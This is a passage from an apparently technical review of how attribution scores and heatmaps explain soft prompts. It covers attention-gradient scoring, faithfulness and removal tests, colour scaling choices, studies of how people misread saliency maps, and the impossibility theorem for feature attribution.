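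Zhang and colleagues then tested whether every response token receives the same contribution from the soft prompt. At layer 5, they replaced the contribution each response token received with the average over all response tokens, which reduced the share of the improvement retained from 80% to 28%. In the single-head formula, this means the bias $\lambda u$ has to vary from one response token to the next. A one-token prompt can vary only the strength of this bias, while 256 tokens can also vary its direction. A heatmap averaged over the whole response doesn't show this variation.

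The experiment covers one soft prompt, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. It measures agreement with the teacher's next-token probabilities on existing solutions, so it is unclear how many mathematics problems the model would solve under each mask.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Attention weights say nothing about the output a researcher wants to explain. One way to include the output is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which applies gradient-times-input to the attention map. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, calculate such a score for every pair of positions in layer $l$:

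$$S_l=\left|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

$A_{h,l}$ is the attention map of head $h$ in layer $l$, $L$ is the loss, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The formula sums over heads before taking the absolute value, so contributions with opposite signs from different heads can cancel, as can those from the components of a soft token.

Fan and colleagues used soft prompts of 100 tokens on mathematics problems that the models solve step by step. For each soft token, they added up its scores with all the tokens of the question and the written reasoning. They say that information accumulates on a soft token when this sum is more than ten times the average over the soft prompt. With 100 soft tokens, a token needs more than a tenth of the prompt's total score to qualify. With 20, it would need more than half, and with 10 no token could qualify, so shorter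 prompts need a new threshold.

In a sample of 100 problems, those with accumulation in the early layers often also had high last-layer scores between the soft prompt and the second half of the reasoning. Fan and colleagues then compared 50 correct and 50 wrong answers and found that these last-layer scores were higher on average for the wrong ones. They conclude that soft prompts help when the later steps rely on the question and the earlier steps, but may lead to errors when the later steps still depend heavily on the soft prompt.

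This is a correlation, and the formula itself could produce part of it. As with the XPrompt score, the gradient of the loss tends to be larger when the model gives the target text a lower probability. Wrong answers probably come more often from problems where this probability is low, which would raise the scores of all tokens, including the soft ones. Dividing each soft token's score by the total for all tokens would remove this effect. Harder problems may also have both more wrong answers and a different pattern of attention, which the division would not correct.

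Fan and colleagues also tested an intervention that flags a problem when enough tokens in the second half of the reasoning have a high score with the soft prompt. It then masks the soft token with the strongest accumulation, sets the smallest 10% of the values in the other soft tokens to zero, and has the model answer again. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems.

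| Soft prompt (Llama3-8B) | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Unchanged | 65.5 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
| Random token corrupted | 51.3 | 32.3 | 39.3 |
| Strongest token corrupted, every problem | 65.8 | 34.2 | 39.9 |
| Strongest token corrupted, flagged problems only | 67.6 | 36.3 | 42.5 |

The choice of token clearly mattered on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Corrupting a random soft token lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, while corrupting the strongest one on every problem did not lower it at all. We would expect the reverse if a high score marked the tokens the model needs most. Fan and colleagues interpret the strongest token as harmful, but a useless token, such as a sink that the model can easily move elsewhere, might give a similar result. They also say random corruption lowered accuracy on every task, but on AQuA accuracy rose from 38.5% to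 39.3%.

If both procedures corrupt the soft prompt in the same way, the last two rows imply that corruption gained 2.1 points on the flagged GSM8K problems and lost 1.8 points on the others. Whether a high-scoring soft token helps or hurts therefore depends on the problem, and a heatmap averaged over the dataset would not show the difference.

The gain of 2.1 points on GSM8K is small, about 28 of its 1,319 test problems, but accuracy also rose on the other two tasks and on all three with Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. These gains are unlikely to be luck, unless the flagging threshold was tuned on the test problems. The experiment supports the claim that some soft tokens can hinder the model on particular problems. It doesn't establish that late attention to the soft prompt causes the errors, because masking a soft token removes its influence at every step. A direct test would leave the token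 in place and block attention to it only from the second half of the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' masking results are a reason to run that test before assuming late attention is harmful. In their model, attention from the response to the soft prompt accounted for most of the prompt's benefit. The two findings may both be right, since the prompts were trained differently and the models are different. But they rule out the general claim that a good soft prompt should receive little attention once the model has started its answer.

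### Whether attention is an explanation

Researchers argued about attention maps for years before anyone drew them for soft prompts. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, trained for tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

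Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving out each word. When they shuffled the weights after training, the prediction hardly changed in many cases. For many examples, they could also construct weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but gave almost the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network fixed. A network computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so artificial weights for one sentence don't show that any trained network would produce them.

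So they trained entire networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This was possible to some extent, but harder than the example-by-example results suggested. They then used each network's attention weights, held fixed, in a much simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the artificial ones did, which suggests that they contained information about which words matter. On some datasets, networks that weighted every word equally did about as well as those with learned attention. Learned attention wasn't necessary there, so those datasets couldn't settle the question.

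The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted attention weights to identify the cause of a prediction, which is harder to claim when other weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter allow one prediction to have several acceptable explanations, as long as the weights are informative.

In the one-layer formula, if two soft tokens have the same value vector, only their combined weight affects the output. A head that gives them weights of 0.4 and 0 therefore has the same output as one that gives them 0.2 and 0.2, even though a heatmap would show one dark column in the first case and two paler columns in the second.

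Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because it depends on whether training could produce both versions. In prefix tuning it could, since keys and values are separate learned parameters, so two prefix vectors can have equal values and very different keys. In prompt tuning, the first layer computes both the key and the value from the same soft token, which limits how independently they can vary. Attention weights on soft tokens may therefore be somewhat more informative than those on prefix vectors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

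### Learning which heads to count

Averaging over heads treats them all as equally relevant, including those that spend most of their attention on a sink. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Their score for an earlier token $j$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_h \theta_h\,\bar a_{h,j}$$

Here $\bar a_{h,j}$ is the average attention that the generated tokens give to token $j$ in head $h$, and the sum covers the heads of all layers. The coefficients $\theta_h$ are fitted to the effects of random removals, as ContextCite's weights are, but only once, on many training examples. For a new example, a single forward pass then gives all the scores.

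The coefficients can completely change a ranking, for example when head 1 attends mostly to a sink and has a coefficient of 0.1, while head 2 has a coefficient of 2.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.16 |
| Soft token B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Soft token A ranks first in the plain average and second in the weighted sum.

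Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their method did about as well as methods that need many removals for every new example. They also used the scores to cut less important passages from the context of questions, and the answers improved. These results are good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about removal effects. The method still needs measured removals to learn which weights are informative, which confirms the complaint about plain averages.

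Coefficients derived from ordinary text might not suit a soft prompt, because soft tokens can attract attention in heads that rarely attend to words. The formula also ignores the value vectors, so two soft tokens that receive the same attention from the same heads get the same score, however different the information they pass on. In a decoder-only model, where a soft token's values are the same for every example, a researcher could fit a separate coefficient for each soft token in each head. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 20 soft tokens would need 20,480 coefficients, and fitting them would require many removal measurements.

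## How scores become heatmaps and how people read them

A researcher has to make several choices to turn gradients, removal effects and attention weights into colours, and each choice can change which token looks most important. Readers add further distortions because they don't judge importance by colour alone.

### From numbers to colours

Many gradient methods produce one score per coordinate, which means 2,048 scores for a soft token in T5-XL. A researcher can reduce them to one number by adding them up, by adding up their absolute values (the L1 norm), or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Here are three invented tokens with three coordinates each:

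| Token | Scores of its coordinates | Sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | **1.2** | 0.79 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | **1.0** | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** |

Each rule ranks a different token first. Positive and negative coordinates cancel in the sum, while the L1 norm adds their absolute values. The L2 norm gives more weight to a token whose score is concentrated in a few coordinates.

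Only summing a token's scores across its embedding dimensions preserves the completeness of integrated gradients. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit of the same name for models that generate text. Its translation experiments used the L2 norm for all three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, so the resulting scores are never negative and no longer add up to a meaningful total.

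Dropping the sign can mislead readers even when the scores are accurate. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to classify a fifth, favourable one. They calculated a Shapley value for each example, and all four values were negative, so each example made the model less confident in the answer "Positive". The largest effect, −0.28, came from an enthusiastic review labelled "Positive". In an unsigned heatmap, this example would be the darkest cell, and most readers would probably assume it had helped.

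The same problem arises when a researcher combines scores for several output tokens. Miglani and colleagues also used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. They scored five features of the prompt for their effect on three predicted hobbies. *Palm Coast* scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Its signed total is −0.07, the closest to zero of the five, but its absolute total is 2.23, the largest of the five. *Lawyer* ranks first by signed total and fourth by absolute total.

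For ordinary text, a researcher also has to combine the scores of the tokens that make up a word. If *skept* scores 0.4 and *ical* scores −0.5, the word scores −0.1 if the researcher adds the scores, and −0.5 if they keep the one with the largest absolute value. Inseq's aggregation functions use the second method by default. Interpreto, a newer toolkit, lets the user choose, and FOR-sight-ai's API documentation lists the mean, maximum, minimum and sum among the options. A soft token's score doesn't need to be combined this way, but it still has to be shown on the same colour scale as the other tokens' scores.

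Min-max scaling is a common way to fit scores to a colour scale. It subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides the result by the range, so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An alternative is to divide each score by the highest score.

| Raw scores | Min-max scaling | Divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.92, 0.96, 1, 0.96 |
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.90, 0.03 | 0, 0.03, 1, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.06, 1, 0.03 |

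In the first row, min-max scaling stretches a difference of 0.02 over the whole range from white to dark red. That difference may be noise. If each score is an average over 554 examples, and the values for individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.013. Dividing by the highest score instead gives four nearly identical colours, which represents the scores more fairly.

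Neither method helps in the second row. The score of 0.05 is 2.5 times the score of 0.02, but both cells look white next to 0.90. A logarithmic scale turns the row into 0, 0.24, 1 and 0.11, which separates the low scores but makes the highest look less exceptional than it is. Printing the scores in the cells avoids the problem.

Researchers who draw several maps also have to decide whether to scale them together. If they scale each map separately, dark red can mean 0.26 in one map and 0.90 in the next. Signed scores need a scale with two colours that meet at zero. If the colours meet at the average instead, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 appear as negative, neutral and positive, although all three are positive.

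### The XPrompt maps cell by cell

Ma and colleagues drew two heatmaps for the Winograd task, one before pruning and one after. Each row is a soft token, from T1 to T20. The first column shows the score of the whole token, and the other 16 columns show the scores of its pieces. Darker red means a higher score. In the second heatmap, grey marks the tokens and pieces that XPrompt pruned.

The pruning rate that Ma and colleagues report with the map is consistent with T5-XL. If the map comes from that model, the cell in row T7 and column P4 covers coordinates 385 to 512 of the seventh soft token. If the cell is dark, scaling these 128 numbers slightly up or down by the same percentage would change the loss a lot on a typical training example.

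The first column is hard to compare with the others. If the slopes of a token's 16 pieces vary independently around zero by similar amounts, their sum, the token's slope, varies four times as much as one of them. This makes the token's score about four times that of a typical piece. On a shared colour scale, the first column would look darker than the rest simply because its scores come from sums. It is unclear from the caption whether the columns share a scale.

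The division into pieces is also arbitrary. Reordering the 2,048 coordinates throughout T5-XL, in its embeddings and all its weights, would not change the model's answers, but it would put different coordinates in the 16 pieces and change most of the piece columns. A dark piece is a good candidate to keep when pruning that particular prompt, but there is no reason to think its 128 coordinates form a meaningful unit.

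Most soft tokens scored low and a few scored high, so the map resembles the second row of the scaling table. Pale rows could differ by a factor of two or three and still look the same. XPrompt used such differences to decide which low-scoring tokens to prune, so readers can't check those decisions by eye. Grey sharpens the contrast at the cut-off, because a token just below it turns grey while one just above it stays pale red.

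The maps also leave out the sign of each effect, the words of the sentence and the differences between individual examples. Each map covers one trained prompt, so readers can't tell whether another training run would also produce a few dark rows. A researcher could sort each run's scores from highest to lowest and compare the sorted lists to see whether the concentration in a few tokens is typical. Averaging the maps of several runs wouldn't show this, because T7 in one run need not correspond to T7 in another.

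### How readers judge coloured words

People may also misread a map that has a sensible scale. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English online reviews. Each word had a red background whose strength supposedly showed how much the word mattered to a model that classified the review's sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so Schuff and colleagues could separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words.

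Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, as did words that ranked low in colour strength within their sentence. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that participants partly rated what would have mattered to them. Ratings drifted upwards during the experiment.

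Participants' comments help explain these results. One counted four shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. A third participant, rating a word with almost no colour, wrote that the model probably hadn't noticed it.

In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task. The results confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order of presentation, but not of colour rank. A third study, with 60 new participants, replaced the random colours with colours based on integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Word length and colour rank again had significant effects.

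The third study also compared the heatmap with a bar chart above the words. The bar chart removed the effect of word length, probably because the coloured area no longer grew with the length of the word. The effect of rank remained, so people apparently compare scores within a sentence even when the bars have a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

The colour of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed importance ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values (estimates of Shapley values). With random colours, a word looked less important next to a darker unrelated word, an effect called contrast. In a phrase such as *New York*, the effect could reverse, so that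 a dark *New* made *York* look more important.

There is reasonable evidence that neighbours have an influence, but the details are uncertain. With random colours, two of the three significant neighbour effects had $p$-values of 0.038 and 0.049, which is weak evidence given four tests. Within phrases, the left neighbour mattered with random colours, but the right neighbour mattered with SHAP values. Jacovi and colleagues say their study proves that such effects exist, and they warn against assuming that the effects hold in other settings.

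Neither study used a grid with rows labelled T1 to T20. In such a grid, word length should have little effect because all cells are the same size. Sentiment should have no effect unless someone replaces the labels with words, because a label like T7 has no meaning that a reader could have an opinion about.

The effect of rank seems more likely to carry over. A reader of the XPrompt map will probably judge a row by comparing it with the darkest one, and min-max scaling makes this more likely. Contrast could plausibly carry over too, because most cells have a neighbour on all four sides. Participants' distinction between very light colour and no colour may matter most, since a reader could assume that a pale soft token has no effect on the model. Specialists may be less prone to these errors than crowdworkers, but the experiments didn't include specialists.

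### Display tools and soft tokens

Most researchers draw heatmaps with existing tools, such as Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods. Its developers added functions for language models in 2023, which Miglani and colleagues describe. Users can score single tokens or score several words together as one feature. The library then draws a heatmap with the prompt along the top, the output down the side and a score in each cell.

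Sarti and colleagues built Inseq partly on Captum and gave it a similar layout. Inseq can subtract one map from another, which would help compare the two sentences of a schema pair. With L2 norms, a positive difference means that a word's score was larger in one sentence than in the other, but not that the word pushed the model towards either answer.

These text functions are designed for words, and neither paper mentions soft tokens. Inseq's introductory example takes a text string as input, and its source code stores each input as a token with an ID number. A soft token has no string or ID number in the vocabulary. In Captum's example for language models, the user attaches integrated gradients to the layer that looks up word embeddings. Soft tokens usually join the sequence after this lookup, so the same setup could produce a heatmap of the words that omits the soft prompt without warning.

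Captum's general methods should still work, because they need only a function that turns a list of numbers into one number. A researcher can write a function that takes the soft prompt as input and returns the margin between the two Winograd answers. The researcher then has to make a custom plot of the scores, with labels such as T1 and T2.

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is a graphical interface for exploring a model's behaviour on a whole dataset. According to Sarti and colleagues, in 2023 it didn't directly support models from the Transformers library, so users had to write a wrapper for each one. A wrapper could presumably pass scores for soft tokens to the interface, but the user would have to calculate them.

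### ELIA and VISTA

Some tools add a written explanation to the heatmap. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that uses Inseq to score the words of a prompt for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the heatmap and a list of the highest scores, and writes a description for non-specialists.

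ELIA then has the second model extract the factual claims from its own description, and a program checks them against the scores. The same model judges whether vaguer claims are plausible. This procedure confirmed 56 of 61 claims about integrated gradients, 59 of 68 about plain gradients and 66 of 75 about the effects of removing words.

These percentages, which Eidt and Feldhus call faithfulness, mostly measure whether the text matches the heatmap. One description cited a score of 0.32 between a full stop and the word *It*, and claimed that the model had recognized the need to start a new sentence. The checker marked this as verified because both tokens had peak scores above 0.16. A high score doesn't show that the model recognized anything, and the claim would have passed even if the scores had been wrong.

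Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA. They gave the heatmap a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest ease-of-use rating in the study. On average, participants answered 95% to 100% of the comprehension questions correctly, whatever their experience with language models. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the descriptions helped beginners. But they report no comparison group that saw the heatmaps without descriptions, and the high scores may also mean that the questions were easy.

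A heatmap can look convincing even if its scores were computed without running the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for showing how much each token contributes to a language model's predictions. The method looks up each word of the prompt in GloVe, an older table of word vectors unrelated to the model, and adds up the vectors. It then removes one word at a time and multiplies three measures: the change in the sum's direction, the change in its length, and a score for the word's individual coordinates.

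For the prompt "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the published scores are 10.60 for *AI*, 6.94 for *processes*, 4.24 for *language* and 0.0018 for *The*. The calculation doesn't use a language model, so the scores would be the same for every model and every answer, though most readers would find the ranking sensible. Reordering the words wouldn't change the scores either, because a sum doesn't depend on order. "Mark told Pete many lies" and "Pete told Mark many lies" would get identical scores, although a different person lies in each.

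The published scores can't have come from VISTA's formulas. Removing each of the seven words in turn gives seven shorter sums, which must add up to six times the full sum because each word is missing from only one of them. But according to the published direction scores, five of the seven shorter sums point at least slightly away from the full one. Combined with the published changes in length, this means the seven would add up to at most 0.3 times the full sum in its direction. The numbers were presumably invented for illustration, but the ranking still looks plausible because readers already expect *AI* to matter and *The* not to.

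The same could happen with a soft prompt. Someone could colour T1 to T20 by vector length, without using the frozen model, and the map might well have a few dark rows. Readers can rule this out only if they know which output the scores explain.

### What a caption has to state

A heatmap's caption should name the model, the target and the method, including the baseline if the method uses one. It should say how the researcher reduced each vector to one number, whether the scores have a sign, and which examples and output tokens the average covers. The colour scale needs numbers at both ends and a note on whether all rows, columns and maps share it. For soft prompts, the caption should also give the number of training runs.

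For a map like XPrompt's, that would take only a few sentences:

> This heatmap shows scores for one soft prompt of 20 tokens, trained on the SuperGLUE Winograd task with T5-XL. Each cell gives the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to a mask variable, over 554 training examples processed one at a time. The scores have no sign. The first column shows scores for whole tokens, and the others show scores for pieces of 128 coordinates. All columns share one color scale, from white at 0 to the darkest red at the highest score in the map, which is printed beside the scale. The appendix contains maps for four other training runs.

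In Ma and colleagues' heatmap, darker red means a higher score. The caption explains this and identifies the task, rows and columns, but it omits the model, the target, the scale and the number of runs. Readers can find the formula in the main text but can't recover the scale, so they can't tell whether the darkest token scored slightly higher than the palest or fifty times as high.

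## Testing whether the scores are faithful

A heatmap with a complete caption can still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, from whether it is plausible, meaning it convinces the reader.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the heatmap looked sensible, so they would make better decisions, even though the heatmap doesn't show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by people's opinions of a heatmap or by their success in using it.

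Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Removal tests

The most common proxy is to remove the highlighted tokens and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the model's predicted answer for the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted tokens. Then

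$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the tokens that matter should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those tokens should be enough on their own.

Suppose a soft prompt has four tokens. The predicted answer has a probability of 0.9 if token 1 or token 2 is present, and 0.5 if both are missing. Tokens 3 and 4 don't affect the probability.

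| Highlighted | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Token 1 has the same comprehensiveness as the useless token 3, because token 2 compensates for token 1's removal. Sufficiency distinguishes token 1 from token 3, but it doesn't show that a map highlighting only token 1 omits token 2.

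To test a full ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a prompt of 20 soft tokens, 1% is less than one token, so a researcher would need a different set of cut-offs, such as the top 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens.

DeYoung and colleagues used seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Attention weights agreed best with the human markings on five datasets. LIME, a method that removes random words and fits a linear model to the outputs, had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. The scores that best matched the human markings therefore usually did not best predict the effect of removal. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) also warns that resembling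 human highlights may not lead to high sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

However, LIME has an advantage in this test because it calculates its scores from the effects of removing words. The test is circular because it favours methods that use the same operation. Huang and Chan (2026) make this point in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* about Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation and measures the change. They say Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that record changes in probability. That is strictly true only if tokens contribute independently, since the effects of removing single tokens don't determine the effect of removing a group.

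Circularity is a problem when a researcher takes success in a removal test as evidence that a method reveals the model's reasoning more broadly, but not when the researcher only wants to know what removing tokens does.

A sentence with half of its words zeroed is unlike the training text, so the probability may fall because the model lost information or because the input is strange. Removing the same number of random tokens partly controls for this. On SNLI, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.081, compared with 0.105 for attention, 0.180 for gradients and 0.437 for LIME. Most of the drop for attention could therefore come from damage that random removal also causes.

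It is less clear what counts as a normal input for a soft prompt. The frozen model had never processed the prompt's vectors before prompt tuning, and training optimized them as a complete set. Removing any of them produces an input that did not occur in training, even if the removed tokens contain nothing useful.

### Comparing methods that keep the same amount

In 2024, Zhao and Shan tried to reduce the damage with soft versions of the two measures. Their sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.8 survives in 80% of the samples. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens with those probabilities instead. Both compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. If $D$ is that distance and $D_0$ is the distance for an input of all zeros, then

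$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both measures. Huang and Chan point out that a method can do well simply by giving high scores. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.1, the sufficiency test keeps six times as many tokens for the first.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new scores average a target $\pi$. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01 average 0.335. For a target of 0.5, $\alpha$ is ½ and the new scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Every method then keeps the same expected share of tokens. They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

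The table gives their sufficiency results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention, and DeepLIFT is an older method that propagates scores backwards through the network. Only the ranks can be compared between the last two columns.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Original score (rank) | Corrected score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
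| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.574 (5) |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

Random scores ranked second before the correction because they kept the most words. After it, they ranked last, while attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. This is convincing evidence that the original sufficiency score mostly measured how much text was kept.

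Even with the correction, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than five of the eight real methods on the same reviews. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, random scores beat all eight with Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan note that most methods outperform random scores only when the target is above 0.5. They are unsure whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The power also changes the spacing between scores, so two methods that rank all tokens identically can still get different results.

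Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness with both models, but its lead with Llama depends on BoolQ, where it scores 2.398 and the next best method scores 2.228. Without BoolQ, its average falls from 0.919 to 0.550, below Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model by testing several options on the same metric, which gives it an advantage.

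The ranking also depends on whether the model recalculates its attention weights after tokens are removed, as it does in the main test. When Huang and Chan reused the weights from the original input, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine in average comprehensiveness with Llama. A test for soft tokens also has to specify which weights it uses, since removing one token frees attention for the others.

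### Tests with a known answer

A removal test has no correct ranking to compare the scores with. Researchers can instead construct cases where they partly know the correct scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed the heatmaps. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change when the trained weights are replaced. Some popular methods produced very similar heatmaps anyway, so those heatmaps largely reflected the image rather than the trained network. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a score can depend on the weights and still rank the inputs badly.

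In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers to rely on planted tokens. They added examples in which invented tokens determined the label, making each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a second, a token counted only if a particular other token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

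They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test examples containing the planted tokens, the trained models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, as expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary text dropped by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers, and a faithful method should rank them first.

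Bastings and colleagues measured this in two ways: precision, which is the share of the top $k$ places occupied by the $k$ planted tokens, and how far down the ranking one must go to find all of them. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier researchers had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the choice of baseline, or the choice between the L1 norm and the dot product, could also affect the results significantly.

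These results are a good reason to test the exact configuration a researcher plans to use. They are less informative about cases where the evidence is spread over many words, because a planted token determines the answer almost by itself.

### Equivalent tests for soft prompts

An untrained prompt is the closest equivalent of a network with random weights. As with attention maps, a researcher can recalculate the scores with the starting vectors to see which tokens scored high before training. Those high scores probably don't come from training, but they can still be correct if a token started from a useful word and stayed close to it. Removing the token from each prompt and measuring the effect would help check this.

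Training several prompts with different random seeds tests whether a pattern in the scores is stable. The token at a given position may have a different function in each run, so the comparison is more meaningful if every run starts from the same vectors and only the order of the training examples changes. Even then, scores can differ between runs without being wrong, because two equally good prompts can distribute the same functions differently across their tokens.

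Permuting the tokens separates the effect of a vector from that of its position. Suppose token 3 has the highest score, and a researcher swaps it with token 15. The high score is due to the vector if it moves to position 15, and to the position if it stays at position 3, as might happen with an attention sink. The result is clear only if accuracy stays about the same, because reordering the vectors can also stop the prompt from working.

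A more exact test uses an inert token, which has no effect on the model's output. A faithful score should rank this token at or near the bottom. Blocking all attention to a soft token makes it inert, but this test is too easy for gradient methods because no gradient can reach the token either. A harder version adds a twenty-first token that other positions can attend to, and trains it so that the model's output stays the same whatever the token's strength. An average attention map would fail this version if the token attracted attention without affecting the answer.

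In a soft prompt, the equivalent of a planted shortcut is a token that works as a switch. A researcher could train 19 shared soft tokens together with two alternatives for the 20th and last position, one trained on the normal Winograd labels and the other on reversed labels. If swapping the alternatives flips nearly every answer, the switch determines which of the two answers the model gives, and a faithful score for the difference between the answers should rank it first. Random scores would rank the switch first 5% of the time and give it an average rank of 10.5.

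Researchers have run a few related tests. Aleksandrov and colleagues looked at attention with an untrained prefix and at attention sinks across training seeds. In the XPrompt paper, Ma and colleagues compared masking low-scoring tokens with masking random ones. The results are evidence that the scores are useful for pruning, but they don't show that the scores would pass a test with a known answer. The paper's heatmap covers one trained prompt, with no comparison maps for the starting vectors, permuted tokens, an inert token or a switch.

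### The impossibility theorem

Even a method with attractive mathematical properties can be uninformative about some questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for integrated gradients and the Shapley-based SHAP scores. Their theorem has five main premises:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the total difference from the baseline.
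- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, including functions made of straight pieces that can bend freely outside the range. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.
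- The user relies on the scores alone.

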